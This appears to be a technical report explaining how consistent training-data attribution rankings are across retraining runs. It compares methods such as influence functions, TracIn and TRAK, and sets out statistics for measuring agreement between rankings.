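# Do the same training examples come out as most influential when a model is retrained?

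## What is an influence ranking, and what can change it between training runs?

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. It gives each training example an attribution score, which estimates how much the example affected that output. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s worked out how far a single outlying data point could shift a fitted line. Engineers now apply it to image classifiers and language models, mostly to find wrong labels, explain errors and look for examples planted by an attacker.

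Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a fish. An engineer computes an attribution score for each of the 50,000 training images and looks at the ten images with the highest scores. She then trains the same network again on the same images, changing only the random seed (the starting number for the random number generator). The second model makes the same mistake on the same photograph, but when she recomputes the scores, some of the top ten images are different.

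A training run is one complete training of a model, with its own seed. The query is the test example or model output whose causes in the training data the engineer is looking for, in this case the photograph. An influence ranking is a list of the training examples sorted by their attribution scores for one query, and the engineer's list of ten is the top of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, order the ranking from the most positive influence to the most negative. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call examples with positive scores proponents, because they lower the model's loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) on the query, and those with negative scores opponents.

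The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to take it out and train again. The leave-one-out effect of training example $i$ on a query $q$ is

$$\Delta_i = L(q;\theta_{-i}) - L(q;\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model trained on everything, and $\theta_{-i}$ for those of the model trained without example $i$. A positive value means that the example was helping. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate the idea with four chairs in a second-hand shop. Three of them weigh 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and stand 85, 90 and 95 cm high; the fourth weighs 3 kg and stands 60 cm high. A straight line through all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair that is really 100 cm high. Without the small chair the line predicts 100 cm, so the small chair was an opponent for this query.

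The chair calculation gives the same answer every time because only one line fits best. A neural network has no such unique solution, but the usual definitions ignore this. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns one score per training example. A footnote adds that the randomness of training often makes the model's output a random variable, but the paper treats the output as fixed to simplify the notation. Hammoudeh and Lowd make the same simplification. Most of the formulas below therefore omit the seed, although it affects every quantity in them.

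### How the methods compute their scores

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of all $n$ training examples takes $n+1$ training runs, which is infeasible for large models. The common methods use gradients instead. The gradient of the loss on an example lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Below, $g_i$ is the gradient for training example $i$ and $g_q$ is the gradient for the query. By convention, a positive score marks a helpful example.

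Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from statistics to deep learning, use the formula

$$\text{score}_i = \tfrac{1}{n}\, g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i .$$

The score estimates how much removing example $i$ would raise the loss on the query. Koh and Liang first calculate how the best parameters would move if the example had slightly more weight in training. Removing the example changes its weight by $-1/n$, which cancels the minus sign in their version of the formula. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much a move in each direction would raise the loss on the other training data. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, so Koh and Liang add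 a damping term to the Hessian when the calculation would otherwise fail.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, starts from a different question. It leaves the training set alone and divides up the fall in the query's loss that took place during one actual run. In the ideal case the network learns from one example at a time, and each example gets credit for the change in the query's loss at the steps that used it. The credits of all the examples then add up to the total fall in loss. For small steps the gradients give a good approximation:

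$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{t\,:\,i \text{ used at step } t} \eta_t\; g_i(\theta_t)\cdot g_q(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. This step-by-step form adds up how far each update on example $i$ pushed the loss on the query down. When the network learns from a batch of $b$ examples at once, each term carries a factor of $1/b$.

Replaying every step is impractical, so Garima and colleagues also give a form that needs only a few checkpoints, saved copies of the parameters from different moments of the run:

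$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{checkpoints}} \eta_c\; g_i(\theta_c)\cdot g_q(\theta_c).$$

The checkpoint form measures how much example $i$ would have helped the query if the network had trained on it at each checkpoint. Two identical copies of an image can receive different step-by-step scores because the network trained on them at different times, but the checkpoint form always gives them the same score. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, because the order of the data changes from run to run. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, notes that gradients from a few selected checkpoints may give a less accurate estimate.

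Two simpler scores use only the final model. The gradient dot product, $g_i \cdot g_q$, indicates whether a step that reduces the loss on the training example would also reduce it on the query. It is a single term of the checkpoint sum without the learning rate. The gradient cosine, $g_i \cdot g_q / (\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_q\rVert)$, is the same score with the lengths of the gradients divided out. Length matters because some outlying training examples have very large gradients, so methods that multiply gradients overestimate their influence, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) recounts.

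Representer points, from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), split the network's output for the query into one contribution per training example:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} f_q, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \hat y_i}.$$

Here $f$ is the vector that the last hidden layer produces, $\hat y_i$ is the network's output for example $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. An example contributes a lot if the last hidden layer represents it much like the query and if its own loss is still sensitive to changes in the output. The penalty has two common definitions, so Karthikeyan and Søgaard write $2\lambda n$ where Hammoudeh and Lowd write $\lambda n$, but the ranking is the same. The method treats all earlier layers as fixed. It measures contributions to the output rather than the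 loss, so on a misclassified query a positive contribution can support the wrong answer.

TRAK, finally, borrows from logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians have long had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect. Park and colleagues treat a deep network as if it were such a classifier, with gradients of the network's output as its inputs. These gradients are too long to handle, so a random matrix first shrinks each of them to a short vector $\phi$ of $k$ numbers. Following the formula in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the score for a single model is

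$$\text{score}_i = \phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the short vectors of all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. An example scores high if its vector points the same way as the query's, in a direction that few other examples share, and if the model is still unsure of its label. Park and colleagues combine a handful of trained models in practice.

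All of these methods can also score a training example's influence on itself. This self-influence needs no query, so a training run yields a single ranking for the whole data set. Koh and Liang use it to look for wrong labels in a collection of emails. Garima and colleagues explain that this should work because a mislabelled example is an outlier, and the network can hardly learn its wrong label from any other example. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the same quantity memorization.

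### What differs between two training runs

A network's initial weights are random numbers. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and the initial weights help determine which of them training ends up near. The order of the data also matters. An image seen early in training can change the network a great deal because the network has learned almost nothing yet, while by the end there may be little error left for the same image to correct. Shuffling also determines which examples share a batch. Each update averages the gradients of the whole batch, so the change to the weights depends on which examples are grouped together.

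Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step, so two runs would diverge even with the same initial weights and data order. Hardware adds a little more variation, because a graphics processor does thousands of additions in parallel and their order can affect how the sum is rounded. These differences are tiny at first, but training can amplify them, so a repeated run with the same seed may still produce a slightly different model.

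*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) lists seeds, initial weights, shuffling and batch size among the sources of randomness. The engineer chooses the batch size, though, and changing the seed doesn't affect it. Karthikeyan and Søgaard change initial weights, data order and batch size one at a time, so they can separate the three effects. Most engineers just change the seed, which changes all the random factors at once.

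### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers call a ranking "stable" after quite different tests. Two lists for the same query can come from any of the following comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores computed again on the same checkpoint | Every parameter of the model | Random steps inside the scoring method |
| Another checkpoint of the same run | Initial weights and the course of training up to the earlier checkpoint | How far training has gone |
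| A new training run | Data, architecture and training settings | Initial weights, data order, batches, dropout |
| Another architecture | Data | The structure of the network, and so all of its parameters |

Computing scores again on the same checkpoint tests only the scoring method. For a gradient dot product, this test is uninformative because the same parameters give the same scores, apart from rounding. Two checkpoints from one run share a training history, so agreement between them is weak evidence about a run with a different history. They can also disagree because a network probably learns different classes at different points in training, which is why Garima and colleagues recommend sampling several checkpoints. Koh and Liang compared architectures, using an Inception image network and a support vector machine on the same pictures of dogs and fish. The engineer with two lists retrained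 her model, so only tests that compare separate training runs directly address her problem. Such tests can measure agreement by counting the examples two lists share or by correlating their scores.

The lists may differ because of the scoring method. Koh and Liang avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling training examples at random, then average repeated runs of this procedure to reduce the variance. TRAK's random matrix also introduces noise. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) derives, for a simplified setting, how large $k$ has to be; if it is too small, TRAK's scores may not separate truly influential examples from unrelated ones. A damping term that is too large, however, distorts the scores in much the same way each time, so comparing lists may never reveal the error.

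An accurate method may also produce different rankings because the models themselves differ. Two networks can be influenced by different training images even when they have the same accuracy and make the same mistake on the same photograph. An exact method would then correctly return a different list for each network.

The true effect of removal can vary as well. Removing an image means retraining the model, so the leave-one-out effect $\Delta_i(s)$ depends on the training seed $s$. Karthikeyan and Søgaard define this effect with the same initial weights before and after removal, but they point out that every state of the model still changes from the step at which the missing example would first have appeared. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that ordinary variation between runs makes the effect of a deletion hard to isolate. They call the average influence over all possible runs the expected influence,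 and averaging scores over several models is a way to estimate it.

If the effects of removing training examples change from seed to seed, a faithful method must return different lists. If only the lists change, the method is responding to something in the trained model that is unrelated to those effects. Agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that a method is faithful, since sorting the images by file name would also produce the same top ten every time.

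### Why users need lists that repeat

The need for consistent scores is clearest in data cleaning. An engineer who deletes ten images has to retrain the model, but her list describes the model from before the deletion. Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that examples flagged as mislabelled should be likely to harm other models too, not just the one that produced the scores. Panda and colleagues argue more generally that if scores are inconsistent, nobody can count on deletions changing the retrained model in a predictable way.

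It is less clear whether a list of influential examples needs to be reproducible when it is used to explain a single output. The model in use came from one run, and the list can be right about that model even if no other run would reproduce it. But people tend to read more into such a list. Someone who concludes that ten particular photographs cause networks to confuse dogs with fish is making a claim about the data, which should still hold when the seed changes.

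An outside auditor checking a developer's account of its training data may have to retrain the model on other hardware. If the list of most influential examples changes each time, neither side can use it to settle a dispute. Repeatability matters even more in the search for planted data. Attackers usually cannot know the seed in advance, so, as Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, they design their examples to be influential on average over all initial weights and batch orders. Panda and colleagues look for such examples in the instruction data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where the planted texts are meant to steer the model's opinions.

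## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

The engineer now has two attribution scores for each of her 50,000 images, one from each training run. She can compare the scores, the rankings, or only the top-ranked images. Most of the statistics for this come from feature selection, which means choosing which input variables a model should use. Biologists, for instance, run selection algorithms to find the genes that predict a disease, and they can't interpret the result if every run returns different genes. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 measures of this stability. They warn that researchers may end up choosing the measure that makes their own algorithm look most stable.

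### Correlation across all examples

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of training example $i$ in two runs, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between two runs' scores equals 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and is close to 0 if they have no linear relation. When the two training runs are independent, this correlation is the reliability of the scores. It doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every score in one run doesn't change it. But a few extreme scores can dominate it. Suppose 999 of 1,000 examples have scores that are unrelated between the two runs, with a standard deviation of 1, while one outlier scores 100 in both. The correlation is then about 0.91, even though the order of the other 999 examples is random.

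The Spearman correlation removes this problem by using ranks in place of scores. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of example $i$ and there are no ties,

$$\rho_S = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Two random rankings have an expected Spearman's rho of 0. For more than two runs, researchers usually average rho over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, prove that this average equals $1 - \frac{\bar{v}}{(n^2-1)/12}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $\bar{v}$ is the variance of an item's rank across runs, averaged over all items. The average therefore measures how much ranks move between runs.

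*GUDA* (2026), a paper on attribution for image generators, points out a weakness of Spearman's correlation: it gives every position the same weight. An image that moves from rank 1 to rank 11 lowers the correlation as much as one that moves from 25,001 to 25,011. Most of the 50,000 images probably have almost no effect on the engineer's photograph, so the correlation mainly describes the order of images she will never look at.

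### Overlap between the top lists

Top-k overlap is the number of examples that the two top-$k$ lists share, divided by $k$. Karthikeyan and Søgaard use the overlap above the 90th percentile because users care most about the highly influential examples. This is the same statistic with $k$ set to a tenth of the training set. The overlap doesn't depend on the order within the lists or on the ranking below the cut-off. When $k$ is 10, an example that slips from tenth place to eleventh lowers the overlap as much as one that falls to last place.

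Some overlap occurs by chance. Hold the first run's list fixed and draw $k$ of the $n$ examples at random for the second. Each draw has a probability of $k/n$ of hitting the first list, so the lists share $k^2/n$ examples on average and the expected overlap is $k/n$. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derives this from the hypergeometric distribution and rescales the overlap $o$ accordingly:

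$$o_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{o-k/n}{1-k/n}.$$

Identical lists score 1, and random lists score 0 on average. A negative score means the lists share fewer examples than expected by chance.

Chance overlap also varies from query to query. Two random lists of 100 out of 1,000 examples share 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so sharing 13 would not be unusual. For the engineer's top ten out of 50,000, the expected number of shared images is only 0.002, so even one shared image is unlikely to be a coincidence.

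Many papers report the Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of length $k$ share $m$ examples, together they contain $2k-m$ different ones. Dividing by $k$ gives the conversion

$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m}=\frac{o}{2-o},\qquad o=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

Jaccard values therefore look lower than overlaps for the same lists. For example, an overlap of 50% corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 33%. This conversion is exact for one pair of lists but only approximate for averages, because the relation is not linear. Jaccard similarity is also not corrected for chance, and Kuncheva shows that for random lists it rises steadily as the lists get longer.

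Two rankings of ten items in her paper work well as an example. If the items are training images, the two runs rank them as follows.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Run B | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The top three of run A are images 9, 7 and 2, and those of run B are 3, 7 and 9. They share two images, so the overlap is 2/3. Chance would give 3/10, and the corrected overlap is $(0.667-0.3)/0.7 = 0.52$. The squared rank differences of all ten images add up to 62, which gives a Spearman correlation of $1-372/990=0.62$. Other cut-offs lead to quite different results:

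| k | Shared images | Overlap | Chance level | Corrected overlap | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.80 |

The Jaccard similarity is highest in the table at $k=9$, yet the lists agree slightly less there than random lists would. The corrected overlap more than triples between $k=4$ and $k=5$. Because the conclusion can depend on the cut-off, it is better to report several. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares explanations based on input features, reports overlaps for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%.

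### Rank-biased overlap and the spread of scores

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids the choice of one cut-off by averaging the overlap over all depths, with the most weight on the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and have only some items in common. For lists of length $N$, *GUDA* uses the truncated form

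$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{N}p^{\,d-1}X_d,$$

where $X_d$ is the top-$d$ overlap and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. One can picture a person reading down both lists who continues to the next rank with probability $p$. With $p=0.9$ she reads ten ranks on average.

The truncated form of RBO has a maximum of $1-p^N$, so it can't reach 1. For the two rankings of ten images and $p=0.9$, the RBO is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.65. Random rankings of ten items would score 0.30 on average, so the agreement is about 28% of the way from chance to perfect. That is much lower than the corrected top-three overlap of 0.52, mainly because the two runs disagree about first place. RBO doesn't correct for chance, but the chance level is close to zero for short lists taken from a very large training set.

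Tied scores complicate all measures that use ranks. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, find that RBO can change substantially depending on how ties are handled, and they define versions that treat ties explicitly. Ties occur in attribution, since the checkpoint form of TracIn gives identical copies of an image the same score. If the software breaks ties by position in the data file, it puts tied examples in the same order in both runs, which makes the rankings look more similar than the scores justify.

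The coefficient of variation for a training example is the standard deviation of its scores across several runs, divided by the absolute value of their mean. Panda and colleagues compute it from three seeds and average it over the most influential examples, varying how many they include. It is easy to interpret for examples with large scores but becomes erratic when the mean is close to zero. Scores of 9, 10 and 11 give a coefficient of 0.1, while scores of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1 have the same spread but give a coefficient of 10. The coefficient also does not measure ranks. Doubling every score in one run would raise it without changing the ranking.

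None of these statistics accounts for interchangeable training examples. Two nearly identical photographs may swap places between runs, which lowers the top-k overlap but hardly changes what the engineer learns. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic tables, therefore also adds up scores over all training tasks from the same generating mechanism. This modestly raised stability across seeds and checkpoints for all four attribution methods. For influence functions, stability rose from 0.85 to 0.91.

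### High correlation with different top lists

If the scores from two runs follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation determines the expected overlap at every cut-off. The percentages below are this report's own calculations from that distribution, not measurements.

| Correlation between runs | Overlap of the top 10% | Overlap of the top 1% | Overlap of the top 10 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
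| 0.5 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 85% | 79% |

Even with a high correlation of 0.9, the engineer should expect to lose six of her ten images when she retrains. If scores are normally distributed, an example needs a score about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean to enter the top 1%. An example that just reaches this value in the first run has an expected score of $0.9\times 2.33 = 2.09$ in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so it misses the second list about 70% of the time. Most members of a top list are close to the cut-off, and a stricter cut-off increases the share of examples that got in partly through luck. For normal scores, the overlap falls towards zero as the list gets shorter, for any correlation below 1.

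Real scores need not be normal. If a handful of images have far larger scores than the rest in every run, a short list can be more stable than the table suggests. It can also be less stable. For example, a dataset might have two classes of equal size, with scores near +1 for images of the query's class and near −1 for the others, plus a little noise that differs between runs. The Pearson correlation is then almost 1 because both runs separate the classes, but the order within each class is random. The top 10% of all images is a random fifth of the query's class, so the expected overlap is 20%. Something like this may explain why Karthikeyan and Søgaard found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 for the gradient cosine on handwritten letters, but an overlap of only 35% above the 90th percentile. Normal scores with that correlation would overlap by about 80%.

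*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows a similar gap. It ranks the weights of 75 features and varies the sample of 2,000 prompts rather than the training seed. The weight vectors have cosine similarities of about 0.8, but the Jaccard similarity of the top five features ranges from 0.25 to 0.67, which means that two to four of the five features are shared.

### Low correlation with similar top lists

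The reverse can happen if the same examples have large scores in every run but the signs change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training examples have very large gradients, and in each run a coin flip decides whether each of them helps or harms the query. About 100 get positive scores and make up the top 10%. Each of these has an even chance of being positive in the other run, so the expected overlap is about 50%, five times the chance level. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both zero on average.

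The overlap would be misleading here. The other half of the first run's top list moves to the very bottom of the second run's ranking, so the engineer would take the same images for helpful examples in one run and harmful ones in the other. Comparing the top of one ranking with the bottom of the other reveals such reversals. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments, influence functions gave correlations close to zero but overlaps of about 26%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Sign changes are one possible explanation, but the published averages are not enough to test it.

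### What a sound test of reproducibility requires

A single pair of runs can't separate the causes of disagreement. Karthikeyan and Søgaard first change one factor at a time, training four models for each, then vary initial weights and data order together and compare 50 pairs of models. Both steps are necessary because the effects of separate factors don't just add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of small language models, with five training runs in each condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent, varying both should give about 0.0105, but the result was 0.0082. Five runs give only rough estimates of a standard deviation, but each factor alone seems to produce nearly the full variation. If rankings change when the initial weights are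 fixed, that therefore doesn't show that data order is the main cause.

If the scoring method has random steps, the engineer also needs to compute the scores again on the same checkpoint as a control, to separate scoring noise from the effect of retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) averages scores over independent repetitions to reduce noise, but it counts the randomness of the trained model as part of that noise.

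*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels for the problems on which language models practise, shows how much a control can matter. The labels come from sampling a model's answers. The sets of labelled problems had a Jaccard similarity of 0.751 between training seeds and 0.798 between two evaluations of the same checkpoint. The disagreement was therefore 0.249 with retraining and 0.202 without it, so about 81% of the apparent seed effect also occurred when the model had not changed. The study is not about attribution, so the 81% can't be applied to influence rankings.

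Scoring each model several times allows researchers to estimate both sources of variation. *The FID Lottery* (2026), which examines quality scores for image generators, uses 25 training runs with ten sampling seeds each. It finds that which training run is best depends on whether one takes the mean or the minimum of the ten scores. Researchers testing influence rankings should likewise decide in advance how to combine repeated scores.

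Agreement statistics should be computed separately for each query and then averaged. Suppose the training examples' attribution scores are around 10 for one test photograph and around 0 for another in both runs, and the scores for each photograph vary with a standard deviation of 1, independently between runs. Pooling the scores gives a correlation of 0.96, even though neither photograph's ranking repeats. Karthikeyan and Søgaard avoid this by comparing the runs separately for each of 200 test examples before averaging. Reporting the spread also helps, because an average overlap of 50% could mean that every list changes by half, or that half of the lists change completely and the rest stay the same.

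The chance level $k/n$ may also be too easy to beat. If both runs draw their top 500 images at random from the 5,000 images of the query's class, their lists overlap by 10% on average, compared with 1% if they draw from all 50,000 images. A stricter baseline compares the first run's list for one query with the second run's list for another query of the same class. If these lists overlap almost as much as two lists for the same query, the agreement depends little on the particular query.

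Interpreting a published overlap requires knowing what the researchers varied. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) reports an average Jaccard similarity of 48% between selections of the top 5% of training data, using one gradient method on the model LLaMA-2-7B. This corresponds to two selections sharing roughly 65% of their examples. The researchers varied the wording of the queries, so we can't use this figure to predict how much the selection would change with a new training seed.

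### How certain is the average?

Four training runs form six pairs, but the six comparisons are not independent. Each run belongs to three pairs, so one unusual run affects half of the comparisons. In the extreme case where all differences between pairs come from individual runs, the true standard error of the average is about 2.2 times what the usual formula for six independent values gives. Adding more queries doesn't solve the problem. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that all queries share the same training run, so their errors are correlated.

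The simplest remedy is to compare pairs that have no run in common. Eight runs give four such pairs. A more economical option is to leave out one run at a time and see how far the average moves. Nogueira and colleagues offer a formula that uses all $M$ runs at once. If $p_i$ is the share of runs in which example $i$ makes the top $k$, the stability is

$$\hat\Phi = 1-\frac{\frac1n\sum_i \frac{M}{M-1}\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\frac kn\left(1-\frac kn\right)}.$$

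An example that appears in every list or in none adds nothing to the numerator, while one that appears in half of them adds the most. For lists of fixed length, $\hat\Phi$ equals the average chance-corrected overlap over all pairs of lists. It is also identical to Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between several doctors who each sort the same patients into categories. Here, the training runs correspond to the doctors.

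This connection provides a confidence interval based on how much each run contributes, instead of treating pairs as independent. The interval is approximate and improves with more runs, so it should be read cautiously when there are only three or four. Nogueira and colleagues also adopt a conventional scale for kappa, on which values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent. These labels do not depend on what the list is for, but an engineer who plans to delete the ten images she finds may need more agreement than one who only wants to look at them.

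## How far do the top-ranked examples agree after retraining?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard say they were the first to test how much influence rankings change when a network is retrained from new random weights or with the data in a new order. They used the zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images for training and 200 as queries. They also used the letters A and B from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, with about 800 images for training and 200 as queries. On each set they trained a simple convolutional network, the usual type for images, which classified 95% to 100% of the images correctly.

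They compared all six pairs among four networks that differed only in initial weights, then did the same for data order and for batch size. The 50 pairs that differed in both initial weights and data order are closest to what happens when the engineer changes her seed.

The table gives the average percentage overlap between the top 10% of two rankings. The top 10% is 100 images on MNIST and about 80 on CoMNIST, and two random rankings would overlap by 10% on average. "Ideal TracIn" is the form of TracIn that requires training on one image at a time, so it has no result for batch size.

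| Method | MNIST: new weights | MNIST: new order | MNIST: new batch size | MNIST: weights and order | CoMNIST: new weights | CoMNIST: new order | CoMNIST: new batch size | CoMNIST: weights and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 26 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 25 |
| Ideal TracIn | 55 | 19 | – | 22 | 45 | 22 | – | 23 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 56 | 79 | 75 | 62 | 63 | 70 | 68 | 61 |
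| Representer points | 62 | 84 | 80 | 68 | 64 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| Gradient dot product | 59 | 82 | 76 | 58 | 63 | 75 | 71 | 65 |
| Gradient cosine | 55 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 35 | 50 | 43 | 35 |

When a model is retrained from new initial weights, the two top-100 lists for an MNIST query share 26 images under influence functions, 56 under checkpoint TracIn and 62 under representer points. After correction for chance, these overlaps are 0.18, 0.51 and 0.58. On the conventional scale for kappa, the first is poor and the other two are in the middle range. If only the data order changes, representer points reach a corrected overlap of 0.82, which is excellent on the same scale.

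Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all of these methods extremely sensitive to initial weights, data order and batch size. This is fair for influence functions, and for ideal TracIn when the data order changes. It seems too strong for representer points and checkpoint TracIn, since most of each list reappears after retraining. Still, even with the four most stable methods, an engineer who deleted the top 100 MNIST images after one run would delete 32 to 42 that are missing from the second run's list.

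New initial weights change the top lists more than a new data order does, except with ideal TracIn. On MNIST, ideal TracIn's overlap is 55% when the order stays the same and 19% when it changes. Karthikeyan and Søgaard expected this, because ideal TracIn uses the network after every step, while their checkpoint version uses only the networks saved at the end of each pass through the data.

On MNIST, checkpoint TracIn has a higher overlap when the weights and data order both change (62%) than when only the weights change (56%), and the gradient cosine and representer points show similar gaps. This is odd, because changing a second factor should not normally make rankings more alike. The four networks in the weights-only comparison, or the one data order they shared, may have been unusual. Either way, differences of five or six points in this table are probably too small to interpret.

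### Correlations in the same experiment

The correlations put the methods in a different order. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Method | MNIST: new weights | MNIST: new order | MNIST: new batch size | MNIST: weights and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.43 | – | 0.41 / 0.49 |
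| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Representer points | 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.60 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.90 |

| Method | CoMNIST: new weights | CoMNIST: new order | CoMNIST: new batch size | CoMNIST: weights and order |
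|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.21 / 0.50 | – | 0.24 / 0.57 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.79 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.71 / 0.93 |
| Representer points | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.86 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.62 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.94 |
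| Gradient cosine | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.83 |

When a model is retrained on CoMNIST with new initial weights and a new data order, the gradient cosine scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.99, but the top-ranked examples overlap by only 35%. The gradient dot product has a lower correlation, 0.53, but a higher overlap, 65%. Choosing a method by its Pearson correlation would therefore give one of the least stable top lists.

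Influence functions have correlations near zero in every column. The networks were small enough for Karthikeyan and Søgaard to invert the Hessian exactly, so random sampling inside the scoring method can't be the reason. But they found that small changes in the damping term changed the scores a lot, so the disagreement may come partly from an unstable calculation as well as from real differences between the networks.

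These experiments leave some of the engineer's questions unanswered. Her photograph was misclassified, but the networks classified almost all of the queries correctly. The smallest list in the experiment has about 80 images, while she reads ten. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also report only averages, so readers can't tell how much the overlap varies from query to query.

### A method designed to be consistent

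Panda and colleagues trained two versions of a network with one hidden layer on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of class 1. On their conference poster, they report that one of these images had an influence-function score of 8.65 when it came early and 3.42 when it came later. Its TracIn score fell from 9.86 to 3.87 and its TRAK score from 6.04 to 3.52. The size of the effect may not be typical, because this is one image at the start of training, where position probably matters most.

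Their own method, f-INE, defines influence as the result of a statistical test. In principle, the test involves training many networks with an example and many without it, then trying to tell from a network's loss on the query which group it belongs to. If the example's effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs, the example has little influence. Doing this literally would take hundreds of training runs per example.

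f-INE replaces those runs with measurements from a single run. After each pass through the data, it draws a random batch of training examples, adds the example of interest, and averages the dot products between their gradients and the gradient of the query. It then does the same for another batch without the example. To remove trends that all examples share, it subtracts the corresponding signal from a second, auxiliary network. The result is two collections of numbers, and the score measures how well a threshold separates them:

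$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

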